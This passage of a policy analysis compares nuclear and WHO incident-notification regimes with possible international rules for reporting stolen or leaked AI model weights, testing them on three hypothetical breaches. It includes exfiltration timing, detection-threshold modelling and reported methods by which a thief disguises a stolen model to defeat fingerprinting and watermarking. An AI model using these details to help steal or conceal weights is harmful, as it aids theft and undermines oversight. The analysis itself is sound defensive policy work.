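WHO can act on reports from doctors, journalists or other countries without waiting for the government concerned to come forward, and can ask that government to verify them. The state then has 24 hours to reply and provide the information it has. Other states must also tell WHO about a risk outside their territory that they discover through an infected traveller or a contaminated product, as far as practicable within 24 hours.

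Governments notify WHO rather than every country directly. WHO generally keeps a notification from other states until, for instance, it has declared an international emergency or confirmed that the disease has crossed a border. It can also share the information if the nature of the disease agent makes control measures unlikely to succeed. This confidentiality reduces the harm a government risks by reporting early, when the outbreak may still die out. A similar rule for stolen weights could keep a report confidential for the first days, while police try to seize the only copy. Once the thief had made further copies, containment would be unlikely to succeed, so the central body could tell everyone.

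Read literally, the Regulations might already cover some thefts. They define an event to include "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", and countries must report unusual public health events whatever their origin. Theft of a model that could guide somebody through making a pathogen arguably creates such a potential. Few health ministries would read the Regulations this way, because the same argument could cover a stolen laboratory manual and the annex's examples concern patients, symptoms and travel. A government could more plausibly use the consultation provision, which covers events that don't require notification. The warning would then at least reach officials who know about pathogens, whom a CSIRT may struggle to find.

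### The 2025 amendments and the American withdrawal

Amendments to the Regulations, several of which respond to the COVID-19 pandemic, took effect on 19 September 2025. The flow chart now expressly covers clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause. If a state declines WHO's help and the risk is great enough, WHO now "should", rather than "may", share what it knows with other countries. A state that is unsure whether an event qualifies "should" consult WHO, which used to be optional. The amendments also create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee of states that supports implementation but can't punish anyone.

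When the amendments took effect, they applied to 182 of the 196 parties. Eleven countries had rejected them, seven because their parliaments had yet to approve them. The United States objected to their substance. The US health department announced the rejection on 18 July 2025 in its *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy* (2025). The government saw the amendments as a threat to American sovereignty, although they give WHO no power to order lockdowns or travel bans.

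The United States then went further and moved to leave WHO itself. HHS dates the formal exit to 22 January 2026 and reports that it has ended all funding, recalled its staff and left WHO's technical working groups. Whether the exit is legally complete is disputed. When the country joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided it paid its dues for the current fiscal year. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* (2026) puts the arrears at $133 million or more and concludes that the United States is still a member. WHO also appears to treat it as one, since the organization's 2026 assembly suspended American voting rights for the following year over the unpaid dues, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*.

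It is less clear whether the Regulations still bind the United States. The United States rejected only the amendments, not the 2005 version, and a country can be a party to the Regulations without belonging to WHO. HHS doesn't address the question in its account of the withdrawal. In practice, the United States will now notify WHO only if its government chooses to, whether or not it is legally bound.

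The US government plans to replace WHO with direct agreements with individual countries. Lawrence Gostin, an expert on public health treaties, told Fortune (2026) that he doubted it would reach more than a couple of dozen agreements, and asked whether China, where many new viruses first appear, would sign one. Bilateral agreements might work better for reporting thefts and leaks of AI weights, because frontier developers are in so few countries. But they would leave out most of the countries at risk unless the United States had a reason to make a deal with each one.

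### Five cases

The table shows how the news got out in the most important cases. Chernobyl happened before the Convention existed, and SARS before the 2005 Regulations.

| Event | When it began | How others first learned | First official account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | 26 April 1986 | Radiation alarms in Sweden, 28 April | Soviet television, evening of 28 April |
| SARS | First known case 16 November 2002 | Rumours reaching WHO's Beijing office, 10 February 2003 | China, 11 February 2003 |
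| Fukushima | 11 March 2011 | News of the earthquake, the same day | Japan, the same day |
| Ruthenium-106 cloud | About 26 September 2017 | Air monitors across Europe, within about a week | None |
| COVID-19 | First known cases December 2019 | A Wuhan health notice and online alerts, 31 December | China's reply to WHO, 3 January 2020 |

After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet government said nothing for more than two days. Workers arriving at the Forsmark power plant in Sweden, over 1,000 kilometres away, set off radiation alarms, and Swedish scientists used the wind direction to trace the contamination. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident. Poland also relied on its own measurements, and from 29 April it gave more than 10 million children iodine to protect their thyroid glands. Poland's response shows how useful a warning is when a government can hand out a cheap remedy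 within hours, but there is no remedy as simple as iodine for a stolen model.

Fukushima was the first big test of the Convention. Japan told the IAEA about the emergency on the day of the earthquake, when the disaster was already world news, but the details came much more slowly. The IAEA later acknowledged that communication with Japan's contact point had been difficult until the agency's director general flew to Tokyo and left liaison officers there. On 16 March, the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 kilometres from the plant, four times the radius of Japan's own evacuation zone. In April, South Korea complained that it had received no warning before the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea.

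A worse failure came in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations in much of Europe recorded ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked governments for an explanation, and none reported an accident. Russia's weather service eventually published very high readings from near Mayak, a nuclear complex in the southern Urals, but the state nuclear company denied responsibility. In 2019 Olivier Masson and dozens of colleagues combined more than 1,300 measurements and concluded that the release had probably come from Mayak, but nobody has admitted to it.

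Russia could have argued that it had no legal duty to report the accident, even if it happened at Mayak. The amounts that reached western Europe were too small to harm anyone, so the release was arguably not significant for another country's safety. A government whose model was stolen could similarly argue, for example, that the thief probably lacked the hardware to run it, and other states would have no way to check that claim.

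SARS exposed a different weakness in the old Regulations, which required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China therefore had no duty to report a new form of pneumonia. It first gave WHO figures, 305 cases and five deaths, 87 days after the first known patient fell ill and a day after WHO's office had heard rumours of a strange disease. SARS went on to infect people in more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800. The revision that followed introduced the flow chart and gave WHO the power to follow up rumours.

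The COVID-19 outbreak tested that revision. WHO learned of the outbreak from a public notice by Wuhan's health commission and from online disease alerts. It asked China for verification on 1 January 2020, got an answer on 3 January, a day after the limit, and told other governments on 5 January. China didn't confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, though an independent panel later found that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The rule on unofficial reports worked reasonably well and got the first facts out within days, but it couldn't make a government volunteer the most important fact, that the virus was spreading between people.

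### How long notification takes

Emily Chan and colleagues used WHO's public outbreak reports to compare some of these delays in 1996 and 2009. In 1996, a median of about 30 days passed between the start of an outbreak and its discovery, and 40 days before the public heard about it. By 2009, these figures had fallen to about 14 and 19 days. The new Regulations had been in force for only two of those years, so wider use of the internet probably explains much of the improvement.

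Aaron Bochner and colleagues (2023) examined 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The countries detected 54% of the events within a week of their start. The responsible health authority heard about the event within a day of detection in 71% of cases. Detection was the harder step, and it would be for AI weights too, because an intruder may go unnoticed for years.

Neither study measures the time between a government learning of an event and telling WHO, which is the delay that matters most here. That delay is partly political, and a government that waited on purpose has little reason to record when it first knew. The same problem would make it hard to judge a notification system for AI weight thefts and leaks by its published statistics.

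### What other countries can detect for themselves

Both regimes benefit because nuclear accidents and outbreaks are hard to hide for long. Radioactive particles drift across borders, where many governments have sensors, and a worldwide network built to detect nuclear tests also picks up reactor accidents. Infected people cross borders too. Thailand reported a traveller from Wuhan with the new coronavirus on 13 January 2020, a week before China confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. A government deciding whether to report therefore has to assume that others will soon find out, and that hiding the event will then look worse than the event did.

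Foreign sensors would not detect someone quietly copying a model. The transfer looks like any other encrypted traffic, and the thief can run the copy in an ordinary-looking data centre. Other countries might eventually notice more capable cyber attacks, but they couldn't easily tell whether the attackers were using a stolen model or had tricked a legitimate one into helping them. An intelligence agency spying on the thief could know about the theft, but it would be reluctant to reveal how it knew. So the home government could reasonably expect to keep the theft secret for months, or forever.

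Other countries can detect a public leak of weights without being notified, but not a secret theft, so a notice is least useful after a leak. Anyone can download the leaked files, and a developer or government that holds the hashes can confirm in minutes that they are genuine. This is better evidence than the ruthenium measurements, which took many scientists to interpret and still left room for denial. Other states could also test the leaked model themselves.

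Lawmakers can partly make up for the lack of a sensor that detects thefts by giving more people a reason to report them. If the EU's five-day rule requires an American developer to tell the AI Office about a theft, the US government is no longer the only one that knows, and it has less to gain from staying quiet. A cloud host that sees the transfer, or an employee with legal protection for speaking out, could play the part that doctors and local officials played in Wuhan. All these sources are weaker than a network of radiation monitors, which runs regardless of anyone's wishes, because they depend on somebody near the developer noticing the theft and being willing to talk.

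Detection also doesn't always pressure a country into admitting an accident. Europe's monitors detected the ruthenium within days, but Russia admitted nothing during seven weeks of questions. The countries under the cloud could still protect their people without Russia's help, because they had measured the ruthenium and knew it was harmless. A country that suspects a theft of weights can't take such a measurement, so it needs the developer or the home government to tell it which model was stolen and what that model can do.

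### A central body and its members

The IAEA and WHO each turn one report into a warning for nearly every country. They also give governments that distrust one another a neutral place to send information, and they employ experts who can tell whether a report makes sense. There is no such body for AI. The EU's AI Office comes closest, but it has no duty to warn countries outside the EU. The IAEA could receive a notice about a model good at nuclear engineering, and WHO one about a model good at biology, but neither employs people to assess AI models. Most stolen models would also be dangerous mainly for their hacking abilities.

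A central body that kept the location of every known stolen model would also become a target for intelligence services that wanted a copy. WHO faces less of this risk, because few governments would want to steal its information about patients and viruses. The central body could avoid most of the risk by accepting only notices that leave out the address of the server holding the model.

Any country can have an outbreak, so the health Regulations need almost every country to send notifications. Only some countries have reactors, but fallout can reach the others, and the nuclear Convention has more than 130 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Frontier AI developers are concentrated in the United States, with strong competitors in China, so an agreement on weights would need very few countries to send warnings. Any other country could receive them without promising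 anything in return. This would make the agreement easier to negotiate but also fragile, because one country's departure could remove most of the models from its coverage.

The American withdrawal from WHO shows that this is a realistic danger. WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* records that its assembly also took note of Argentina's notice of withdrawal. But the United States appears to have stayed in the IAEA, and President Trump left the agency off the list of 66 organisations he ordered the government to leave in January 2026. One plausible reason is that the IAEA inspects other countries' nuclear programmes, which serves American security. An AI body might last longer if it likewise gave the US government information it wanted, such as whether a Chinese developer had lost control of a model.

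The Regulations have wide reach partly because of an unusual rule that an amendment binds every party that doesn't reject it within 10 months, so governments that do nothing are bound. Countries had to join the nuclear Convention one by one, and after 40 years dozens still haven't. WHO's constitution gives its assembly this power over health rules. No existing organisation has the same power over AI, so countries would have to join the first agreement on weights one by one, which is slower.

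### How the danger spreads, and what it costs to admit it

Fallout follows the wind and weakens over time, which is why the Convention includes the weather in its list of what a notification should contain. A virus also takes time to travel, and border checks or quarantine can slow it down. A copied model can be sent anywhere immediately, and no state would count as "physically affected" under the Convention's test. A more sensible test would be based on what the model can do, and would treat every country vulnerable to those capabilities as a possible target.

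Stolen weights are easier to deal with in one way, because a virus spreads without anyone intending it, whereas a thief may prefer to keep a valuable model exclusive. A spy agency that stole the weights to study them might never pass them on. Other states could then tolerate a few days' delay in notification while the police pursued the thief, but nobody would know at the outset whether the thief planned to share the weights.

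A nuclear accident or an outbreak harms the country where it starts. Japan needed foreign help at Fukushima, and a government fighting an epidemic usually wants vaccines, experts or money, which gives it a reason to contact WHO. A weight theft doesn't disrupt the home country's power plants or hospitals, so its government has less need for help from those it would be warning.

In all three fields, countries can be penalized for reporting honestly. Scientists in southern Africa found the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November. Within two days Britain and other countries had restricted flights from the region, although WHO had advised against such bans. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for good science. The restrictions gave the next country to find a variant a reason to hesitate before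 reporting it.

Other states have no obvious equivalent of a flight ban to use against a country that reports a weight theft. They might stop buying the developer's services or demand that it improve its security, but cutting off the developer wouldn't reduce the risk, because the thief already has the model. Admitting the theft is more likely to hurt the company, through its share price and its customers' trust, and intelligence services that want to keep watching the thief. Notifying a confidential central body would reduce the commercial harm, but it would help the intelligence services less, because they would worry about who else could read the notice.

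### What a rule for stolen weights could borrow

The nuclear Convention requires the state where an accident began to notify others, which the UN's voluntary cyber norms don't do. It also applies before anyone has been hurt, because a likely release that may cross a border is enough to trigger it. Drafters of a notification rule for AI weights could keep both features and also relay notices through one body. They should replace the undefined test of whether a release is significant, which allowed the ruthenium release to go unexplained, with one that officials can apply on the first day.

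The Regulations include a short list of diseases that must be reported without evidence that a case has harmed anyone else. Smallpox is on the list because experts decided in advance that it was dangerous enough to report every case. A rule for weights could work the same way. Governments would agree on a category of models, such as those that their developers' own tests had found capable of serious cyber attacks or of helping to make biological weapons. Any unauthorised copy of such a model would require notice within a day, even if nobody had used it. Because the developer would already have run the tests, nobody would have to study the risk during a crisis. Some American state laws instead require notice only after a death or injury.

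An automatic rule requiring a notice for every qualifying theft would also make sending one less of an admission, because the notice would show only that a theft had happened. When a government can choose whether to send a warning, sending one suggests that it considers the loss serious and perhaps its own fault.

SARS was not on the list because nobody had heard of it, which shows the risk of relying on a list alone. The Regulations therefore apply the four questions to everything not on the list. An unreleased model could be missing from a list too, because its developer might not have finished testing it. For weights, the questions might be whether the model is much more capable than those anyone can download, whether the thief can probably run it, whether copies may have left the country and whether the same method would work against other developers. Two yes answers would require a notice.

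The list would also need expiry dates. Smallpox is as dangerous now as it was in 1986, but freely available models often catch up with a stolen one within a year or so. Without expiry dates, governments would keep reporting thefts of models weaker than those anyone can download.

WHO's power to ask governments to verify reports is the hardest feature to transfer, and perhaps the most valuable. If a newspaper reported that someone was selling a frontier developer's weights, a central body with a similar power could ask the American government to confirm or deny the report within 24 hours. The rest of the world would then not have to rely on the company's press office for an answer. The body would receive many false rumours, and a rival government could plant some of them to find out what American investigators knew. It would therefore need to require some evidence before asking, such as a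 sample of the files that the developer could check against its own hashes.

The government could also lie. WHO can check a denial against patients who turn up abroad, and an AI body could similarly check one against a sample of the files. If a theft left no sample, the body would have only the denial. Even so, a false answer carries more risk than silence, because an official has to put their name to it and an employee, a court case or the thief may later prove it false.

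## Three weight breaches run through each system

Whether any of these systems would help after a weight breach depends on what the thief took, how, and where the copy went. The following three hypothetical cases test them in different ways:

- **Secret theft:** a rival state's intelligence service copies an unreleased model from a Californian developer.
- **Public leak:** an employee of the same developer posts the weights of its current model on a public website.
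- **Shared supplier:** one intruder breaks into a software supplier and uses its access to reach developers in California, Brussels, London and Tokyo.

A warning could help someone stop the copying, protect the next developer targeted or prepare for misuse of the model. The time available ranges from minutes to months, so a reporting deadline that is far too late for stopping a copy can still be early enough for preparing hospitals and banks.

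### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table compares three speeds with the deadlines in NIS2 (24 and 72 hours) and in the AI Act's Code of Practice (five days). It generously assumes that the developer notices the copying as soon as it starts and does nothing to stop it.

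| Speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Copied after 24 hours | After 72 hours | After five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | All | All | All |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | All | All | All |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 1% | 3% | 5% |

At the two faster speeds, the thief has the whole model before the first report is due. At the slowest speed, a developer that has noticed the copying can cut the connection without telling any authority. Reporting deadlines therefore do almost nothing to stop the copying, but they matter for what happens afterwards.

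A thief might copy slowly to avoid attention, since 10 gigabytes a day averages less than 1 megabit per second. *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (2025) models an attacker who has a fixed amount of data to steal and chooses how many periods to spread it over. The defender inspects traffic that exceeds the usual level by a set margin, from 1.5 to 3 standard deviations. Low thresholds stopped almost all the theft in the model, but inspecting so much traffic could cost more than it saved. If traffic followed a normal distribution, the lowest threshold would flag about one innocent period in 15, and the highest about one in 740. A frontier developer has so much to lose that it can justify a low threshold around its weights, even if it can't afford one for the whole company.

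Data on real intrusions suggest that slow copying often works. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, measures how long intruders stay in a network before anyone detects them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and a median of 122 days for espionage. A thief copying 1 terabyte has to move about 71 gigabytes a day to finish in 14 days, but only about 8 gigabytes a day to finish in 122. A spy who took three weeks to find the weights and then copied 10 gigabytes a day would finish at about the time the typical espionage victim noticed the intrusion.

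These medians are only a rough guide to weight theft. They leave out undiscovered intrusions, which probably lasted longer, and a frontier developer may monitor its weights more closely than most companies monitor any of their systems. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a suspected Chinese campaign that went undetected for an average of 393 days, far longer than the medians. The intruders put malware on network appliances, such as firewalls and virtualisation servers, that can't run ordinary security software. In several cases they used valid credentials to log in to companies' internal code stores and download whole repositories, much as a thief would download weights.

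Long delays also make the notice less informative. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, as Kutscher points out, so an investigator who arrives on day 393 may find no record of the break-in. The developer might then not know which version of a model was stolen, or whether the thief got all of it.

At the other extreme, the security company Palo Alto Networks found that the fastest intruders went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes, SecurityBrief Asia reports. The company's figures come from more than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries. An intruder that fast, with a 1-gigabit connection, could steal a trillion-parameter model in under four hours.

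The July 2026 incident involved no known theft of weights, but it shows how slow the human part of notification can be. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, relays a report that OpenAI admitted the intrusion to the victim ten days after it happened. OpenAI hadn't noticed the intrusion for some of that time. In ten days, a thief copying 100 gigabytes a day could take the whole model.

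Developers may also first learn of a breach from someone else. In 2025, victims detected the intrusion themselves in only 52% of Mandiant's cases.

### A rival state copies an unreleased model

Suppose the intelligence service copies 10 gigabytes a day and the developer discovers the theft on day 122, just after the copying finishes. The table shows what each system would then do. In all three cases, the nuclear-style and health-style rows assume a new agreement on AI that copies those regimes' rules and includes the United States.

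| System | Who hears | Duty to tell them | How soon after discovery | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Perhaps the AI Office and the Irish authorities | Doubtful, because the model is unreleased | Five days for the AI Office, 24 hours under NIS2 | Warn member states |
| UN | The country whose servers the thief used | None, only a voluntary norm | No deadline | Secure the server and its logs |
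| Allied | Probably the other Five Eyes countries first | None | Hours, if Washington agrees | Search for the same intruder |
| Nuclear-style | Every party, including the thief | Binding, if Washington considers the theft significant | "Forthwith" | Prepare for misuse |
| Health-style | A central body, in confidence | Binding, if the theft meets the agreed criteria | Up to three days after the national authorities hear | Decide whether to tell other countries |

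Only the nuclear-style system would give a country such as Kenya a right to be notified. But it is also the system Washington could avoid most easily, by calling the theft insignificant or the model military. The health-style body could tell everyone quickly if it followed WHO's rule on dangers that are unlikely to be contained. The theft would fall under that rule because nobody can seize a copy from an intelligence service's own data centre.

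All these international duties fall on the US government, though, and their weakest point is that the government first has to hear about the theft from the developer. California's reporting law wouldn't require the developer to report it, since the theft hasn't injured anybody. A treaty would need a domestic law requiring developers to report thefts. Otherwise, it would oblige the United States to pass on information that nobody had to give it.

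Speed matters less here than in the other two cases because the thief has the whole model, probably doesn't want to share it, and may need weeks to put it to use. A notice on day 127, after the five-day limit, would be nearly as useful for preparing defences as one on day 123. The notice's content would matter much more than its timing. The developer may not have finished testing an unreleased model, so in the first notice it might report only that the model finds software flaws better than anything on the market, and send test results later.

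Other American developers have a more urgent need, because the same service may be inside their networks too. Indicators could help them, and the FBI or CISA could share these without an international system.

### An insider posts the weights

In the second case, the employee uploads the files to a file-sharing site on a Saturday night. By Sunday morning, journalists are writing about the leak.

| System | Who hears | Duty to tell them | How soon | What they can do |
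|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Office, and the Irish authorities if the developer counts as a cloud provider | Clear for the AI Office if the developer has signed the Code; uncertain under NIS2 | Five days and 24 hours | Use the risk report that the AI Office already holds |
| UN | Countries whose companies host the files | None, only voluntary norms | No deadline | Ask the hosts to remove the files |
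| Allied | Response teams and, through them, cloud companies | None | Hours | Look for files that match the developer's hashes |
| Nuclear-style | Every party | Binding | "Forthwith", with details to follow | Prepare, using the developer's test results |
| Health-style | A central body, then everyone | Binding duty to answer the body's questions | 24 hours after the body asks | Find out whether the leak is genuine |

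All five systems would be slower than the news. The health-style system would still add the most, because it is the only one that lets outsiders require an answer from the United States. A quick denial would help if the files were fake or contained an older model.

Removing the files might work for the first few hours. A downloader with a 1-gigabit connection needs 2.2 hours to get a complete copy, so a site that deleted the files within an hour would leave most downloaders with fragments, which generally won't run. If the employee instead shared the files directly from a home connection at 100 megabits per second, nobody else would have a complete copy for about 22 hours. An early warning sent at the 24-hour limit would arrive slightly too late. Once several strangers have complete copies, removal only makes the model slightly harder to find.

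The person who posts the weights need not work for the developer. In the 2024 leak that RAND counted as a possible loss of a top model, an anonymous user posted the weights on Hugging Face. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports that they came from an internal model the developer had shared privately with early users. A developer whose customer leaks a model may see no sign of an intruder in its own logs. It would become aware of the breach when the public did, and the reporting deadlines would start then.

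Governments with enough hardware can test a leaked model themselves, though they would need chips with about a terabyte of combined memory just to load it. Britain or Japan could manage that within days, but Tonga probably couldn't and would have to rely on someone else's description of what the model can do.

### One supplier and four developers

Warnings are most valuable in the third case because some of the thefts may still be in progress. The supplier makes software that developers install to manage their AI chips. In the general method Kutscher describes, intruders compromise a software vendor, steal the keys and access tokens it holds for its customers, and use them to enter the customers' systems. The second Fireworks AI attack in October 2026 used a similar method, starting at an outside cloud provider.

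| System | Who hears | Duty to tell them | How soon | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Belgian authorities, then other member states | Likely for the Belgian developer; clear for the supplier if intruders are exploiting a flaw in its product | 24 hours for each first report, with no fixed limit for forwarding it | Warn customers and repair the flaw |
| UN | The supplier's home country, and perhaps Britain and Japan | None, only voluntary norms | No deadline | Help to repair the flaw |
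| Allied | Response teams in all four countries | None | Hours to days | Tell developers to cut off the supplier |
| Nuclear-style | Every party | Binding once weights have left or are likely to | "Forthwith" | Check for the same supplier |
| Health-style | A central body | Binding, if the theft meets the agreed criteria | Up to three days after each country's authorities hear | Connect the four incidents |

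Suppose the intruder starts on the same day at all four developers and copies 50 gigabytes a day from each, so each copy takes 20 days. The Brussels developer notices on day 14, when the intruder has 70% of its weights, and cuts the connection. If the other three hear within 24 hours, the intruder has at most 75% of their weights. If they hear after five days, the intruder has 95% and will finish the next day. If they wait 27 days, as the public did for the advisory on Microsoft's stolen key, the intruder has three complete models.

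The speed of a warning matters only within a certain range of transfer rates. At 100 megabits per second, the intruder would finish copying the weights at every developer on the first day, and at 10 gigabytes a day even the 27-day warning would arrive before the intruder had copied half of each model. Officials can't know which case applies when they receive the first report, so they have good reason to warn the other developers immediately.

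EU law would get the news to Belgium quickly but wouldn't require Belgium to tell the UK or Japan, so a Belgian analyst would have to phone colleagues there. The allied networks fit this case best, because the analyst probably already knows whom to call, and the recipients can act on one sentence naming the supplier. Notion did much the same when it cut its systems off from Fireworks.

The health-style body would be useful later, because if four governments separately reported a theft or an attempted one, its staff could notice that all the victims used the same software. But a developer that caught the intruder early and lost nothing might not report the attempt unless the agreement also covered near misses.

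### What recipients can do with indicators

The name of the supplier would be more useful than a list of server addresses. Yoder and colleagues found that the BRICKSTORM intruders never used the same control domain or copy of their malware against two victims, so an indicator from one company was useless at the next. They recommend that defenders search instead for patterns of behaviour, such as a firewall logging in to a Windows computer, which it should rarely do. They also released rules and a scanning program that recognise the malware by the structure of its code, and several companies have found intruders by scanning their backups with such rules.

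A good notice to other developers would therefore describe how the intruder behaves. For a weight theft, it might describe a service account that reads every file of a model in sequence, or an appliance that sends the same amount of data abroad each night.

None of this reveals where the stolen model is running, because indicators describe the break-in and the thief will probably have moved the files to machines not used in it. Police can sometimes trace the files from the first server if they reach it while its logs still exist, which is the best reason to send a request quickly to the country where the server is located. Everyone else has to prepare for misuse without knowing who has the copy.

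Preparing often means repairing software faster. But Kutscher estimates that attackers now exploit a flaw on average a week before its fix appears, so even a government that installed every update the same day would be exposed. The developer still has the model, so it could help more by letting other governments use it to search their own systems for the flaws that the thief's copy would find. That would take some courage from a company that had just lost control of a model, and the US government might object. But without this access, the defenders would lack a capability that the thief already has.

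If the stolen model is good at biology, recipients could ask makers of custom DNA to check their customers more carefully. They could do this within days, and all they would need to know about the theft is what the model can help someone make.

### Recognising a stolen model by its answers

If a thief sells access to a stolen model under another name, someone may be able to identify it by asking it questions. The two main methods are to build a watermark into the model, such as a secret pattern in certain answers, or to look for a fingerprint, meaning habits the model acquired in training that other models lack. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that nobody can add a watermark to a model that has already leaked. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) presents a watermark that, in tests, survived further training, compression and merging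 with other models.

Fingerprints need no preparation. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong in a consistent way. Many models give the same right answers, but an unrelated model is unlikely to make the same 40 mistakes. The method works as follows:

1. The tester asks the original model 3,000 questions, each with the answers in several different orders.
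2. The tester keeps questions where the model confidently picks the same wrong answer in every order, and where an unrelated model seldom picks it.
3. The tester puts the best 40 of these to the suspect model and counts how often it picks the same wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on 770 pairs of models. The test caught 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs. Verification took 38 seconds. A developer could send a foreign government the 40 questions and expected answers without revealing the weights, and the government could then test suspicious services itself.

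*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on the suspect model's answers. The tester calculates how likely the original model would have been to write each word, then compares this with the same calculation for several unrelated models. At a 3% false alarm rate, the test caught every variant of one Qwen model but only 54% of the variants of a Llama model. Because the tester needs the original weights, a foreign government would have to collect the answers and send them to the developer.

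Such tests have already helped expose one copied model, though its makers had not tried hard to hide the copying. Nasery and colleagues write that public scrutiny, including fingerprinting, led to the withdrawal in 2024 of Llama3-V, which its makers had derived from another open model without giving credit.

A thief who tries to hide can evade identification much more often. Nasery and colleagues acted as a dishonest host and attacked ten fingerprinting and watermarking methods. For eight of them, every identifying question failed to get the expected response. For the other two, 94% and 65% failed. Some attacks blocked the model's most likely first words, where a memorised response would appear, and others filtered out questions made of odd strings of text. The disguised models remained useful to ordinary customers. Stemma came later and uses normal-looking questions, so these attacks may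 not work on it. But Zhang and colleagues did not test it against a thief who knew roughly which questions to expect, and they acknowledge that such a thief could change the model's answers.

False alarms are a bigger problem when a government searches widely. Suppose it tests 1,000 services and one of them runs the stolen model. A 1% error rate would produce about ten false matches, so fewer than one match in ten would be real. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a match as the sole basis for an accusation. They also count distilled models as relatives of the original in their test set, so a match alone can't show whether somebody stole the weights or trained on the model's outputs.

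One study tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and the other up to 20 billion. The trillion-parameter model in these examples is at least 50 times larger, and it isn't clear whether larger models are easier or harder to tell apart. Every method also requires someone to query the suspect model, which the intelligence service in the first case would never let outsiders do. Fingerprinting is most promising after the public leak, when dozens of companies may offer altered versions that no longer match the original hashes.

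### Criteria for an automatic warning

All three cases depend on somebody deciding that the breach deserves an international warning. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose eight criteria for that decision, applied in order:

1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident?
2. Is the incident outside the agreed scope, for example because it involves military use?
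3. Does it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, exfiltration of model weights, or a developer losing control of a model? If so, the warning goes out immediately.
4. Is it part of a pattern that officials should assess as a whole?
5. How severe is the harm, on a five-level scale?
6. Do countries need to work together to contain it?
7. Will irreversible harm reach beyond the country where it started?
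8. Was it a near miss that revealed a risk to other developers or countries? If so, it merits an alert.

The third criterion makes weight theft an automatic trigger, with no need to show harm. The paper's reason is that there is little time to intervene and no single organisation can see the whole path from theft to damage. The developer knows that a copy exists but can't see what the thief does with it, and the eventual victims see only the attack. The paper objects to rules that wait for confirmed harm, like California's, for the same reason.

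Gomez's team tested the criteria on ten documented incidents and on variations of them. Five qualified for international escalation, two for an alert and three for neither. The five included a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, and a Russian network of websites that planted propaganda in AI training data.

None of the ten incidents was a weight theft. The closest was probably an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. It qualified for an alert as a near miss. So the trigger for weights is based on reasoning and comparisons with other fields, such as the diseases that countries must always report to WHO. The team acknowledges that ten incidents can't represent every kind of risk and that other assessors might have judged them differently.

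The order of the criteria could wrongly exclude weight theft. If a person steals a model using a stolen password, no AI system helped to cause the incident, so an official who applied the criteria literally would stop at the first question. That can't be the intended result, since the framework lists weight exfiltration two steps later. Moving the automatic triggers to the top would fix this. The Code of Practice has a similar problem with a model's "involvement" in its own theft.

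With that change, all three hypothetical cases would trigger a warning on the day of discovery. If the London developer caught the intruder before any weights left, the incident would still trigger a warning under the last criterion. The criteria don't specify who should receive the warning or what it should contain, and each country would still follow its own law.

### Whether a notice helps the thief

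The most serious objection is that a warning may reach the wrong people. A thief who learns of the investigation can move the copy and erase the evidence. A second government may learn that a valuable model is now outside its developer's defences, and how the first thief got it.

Intruders do react to being discovered. In one BRICKSTORM case, Yoder and colleagues found a backdoor that the intruder had installed after the victim began its investigation. A timer kept it silent until a date months later, presumably after the investigators had left. However, the intruder seems to have learned of the investigation by watching the victim's network, so withholding the news from foreign governments would have made no difference. Discussing the case on systems that the intruder can't read is a safer precaution.

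Secrecy is most useful while the copying continues, because investigators may want to watch the thief and find out where the files are going. At 10 gigabytes a day, the thief takes another 1% of the model for each day they watch. At 1 gigabit per second, the thief takes 45% in an hour, so the developer has to cut the connection at once. While the copying continues, nobody abroad needs a notice, except perhaps the police in the country receiving the files. Once the developer cuts the connection, the thief can guess why, and keeping the theft secret from other countries is much less useful.

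A partial notice can still leave out where the copy is and how investigators traced the thief. The method of entry is harder to handle. In the supplier case, other developers need to know it immediately, but any other government that wanted to steal a model could use it too. The suspected leak before the Exchange repairs illustrates this risk. However, there are few frontier developers, so a government could give the method only to them and their national response teams, under a restrictive Traffic Light Protocol label, and send everyone else a description of what the model can do.

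The objection is much stronger in some of the three cases than in others. It has almost no force after a public leak, because the thief announced the theft. In the supplier case, silence may help the thief more than a warning would, since it gives the thief time to finish copying from the other developers. The objection is strongest after the secret theft by a rival state, because a notice to every party would also go to the thief. In that case, delaying the notice by a week or two would do other countries little harm if other developers had already received a confidential warning and the delay had a fixed end.

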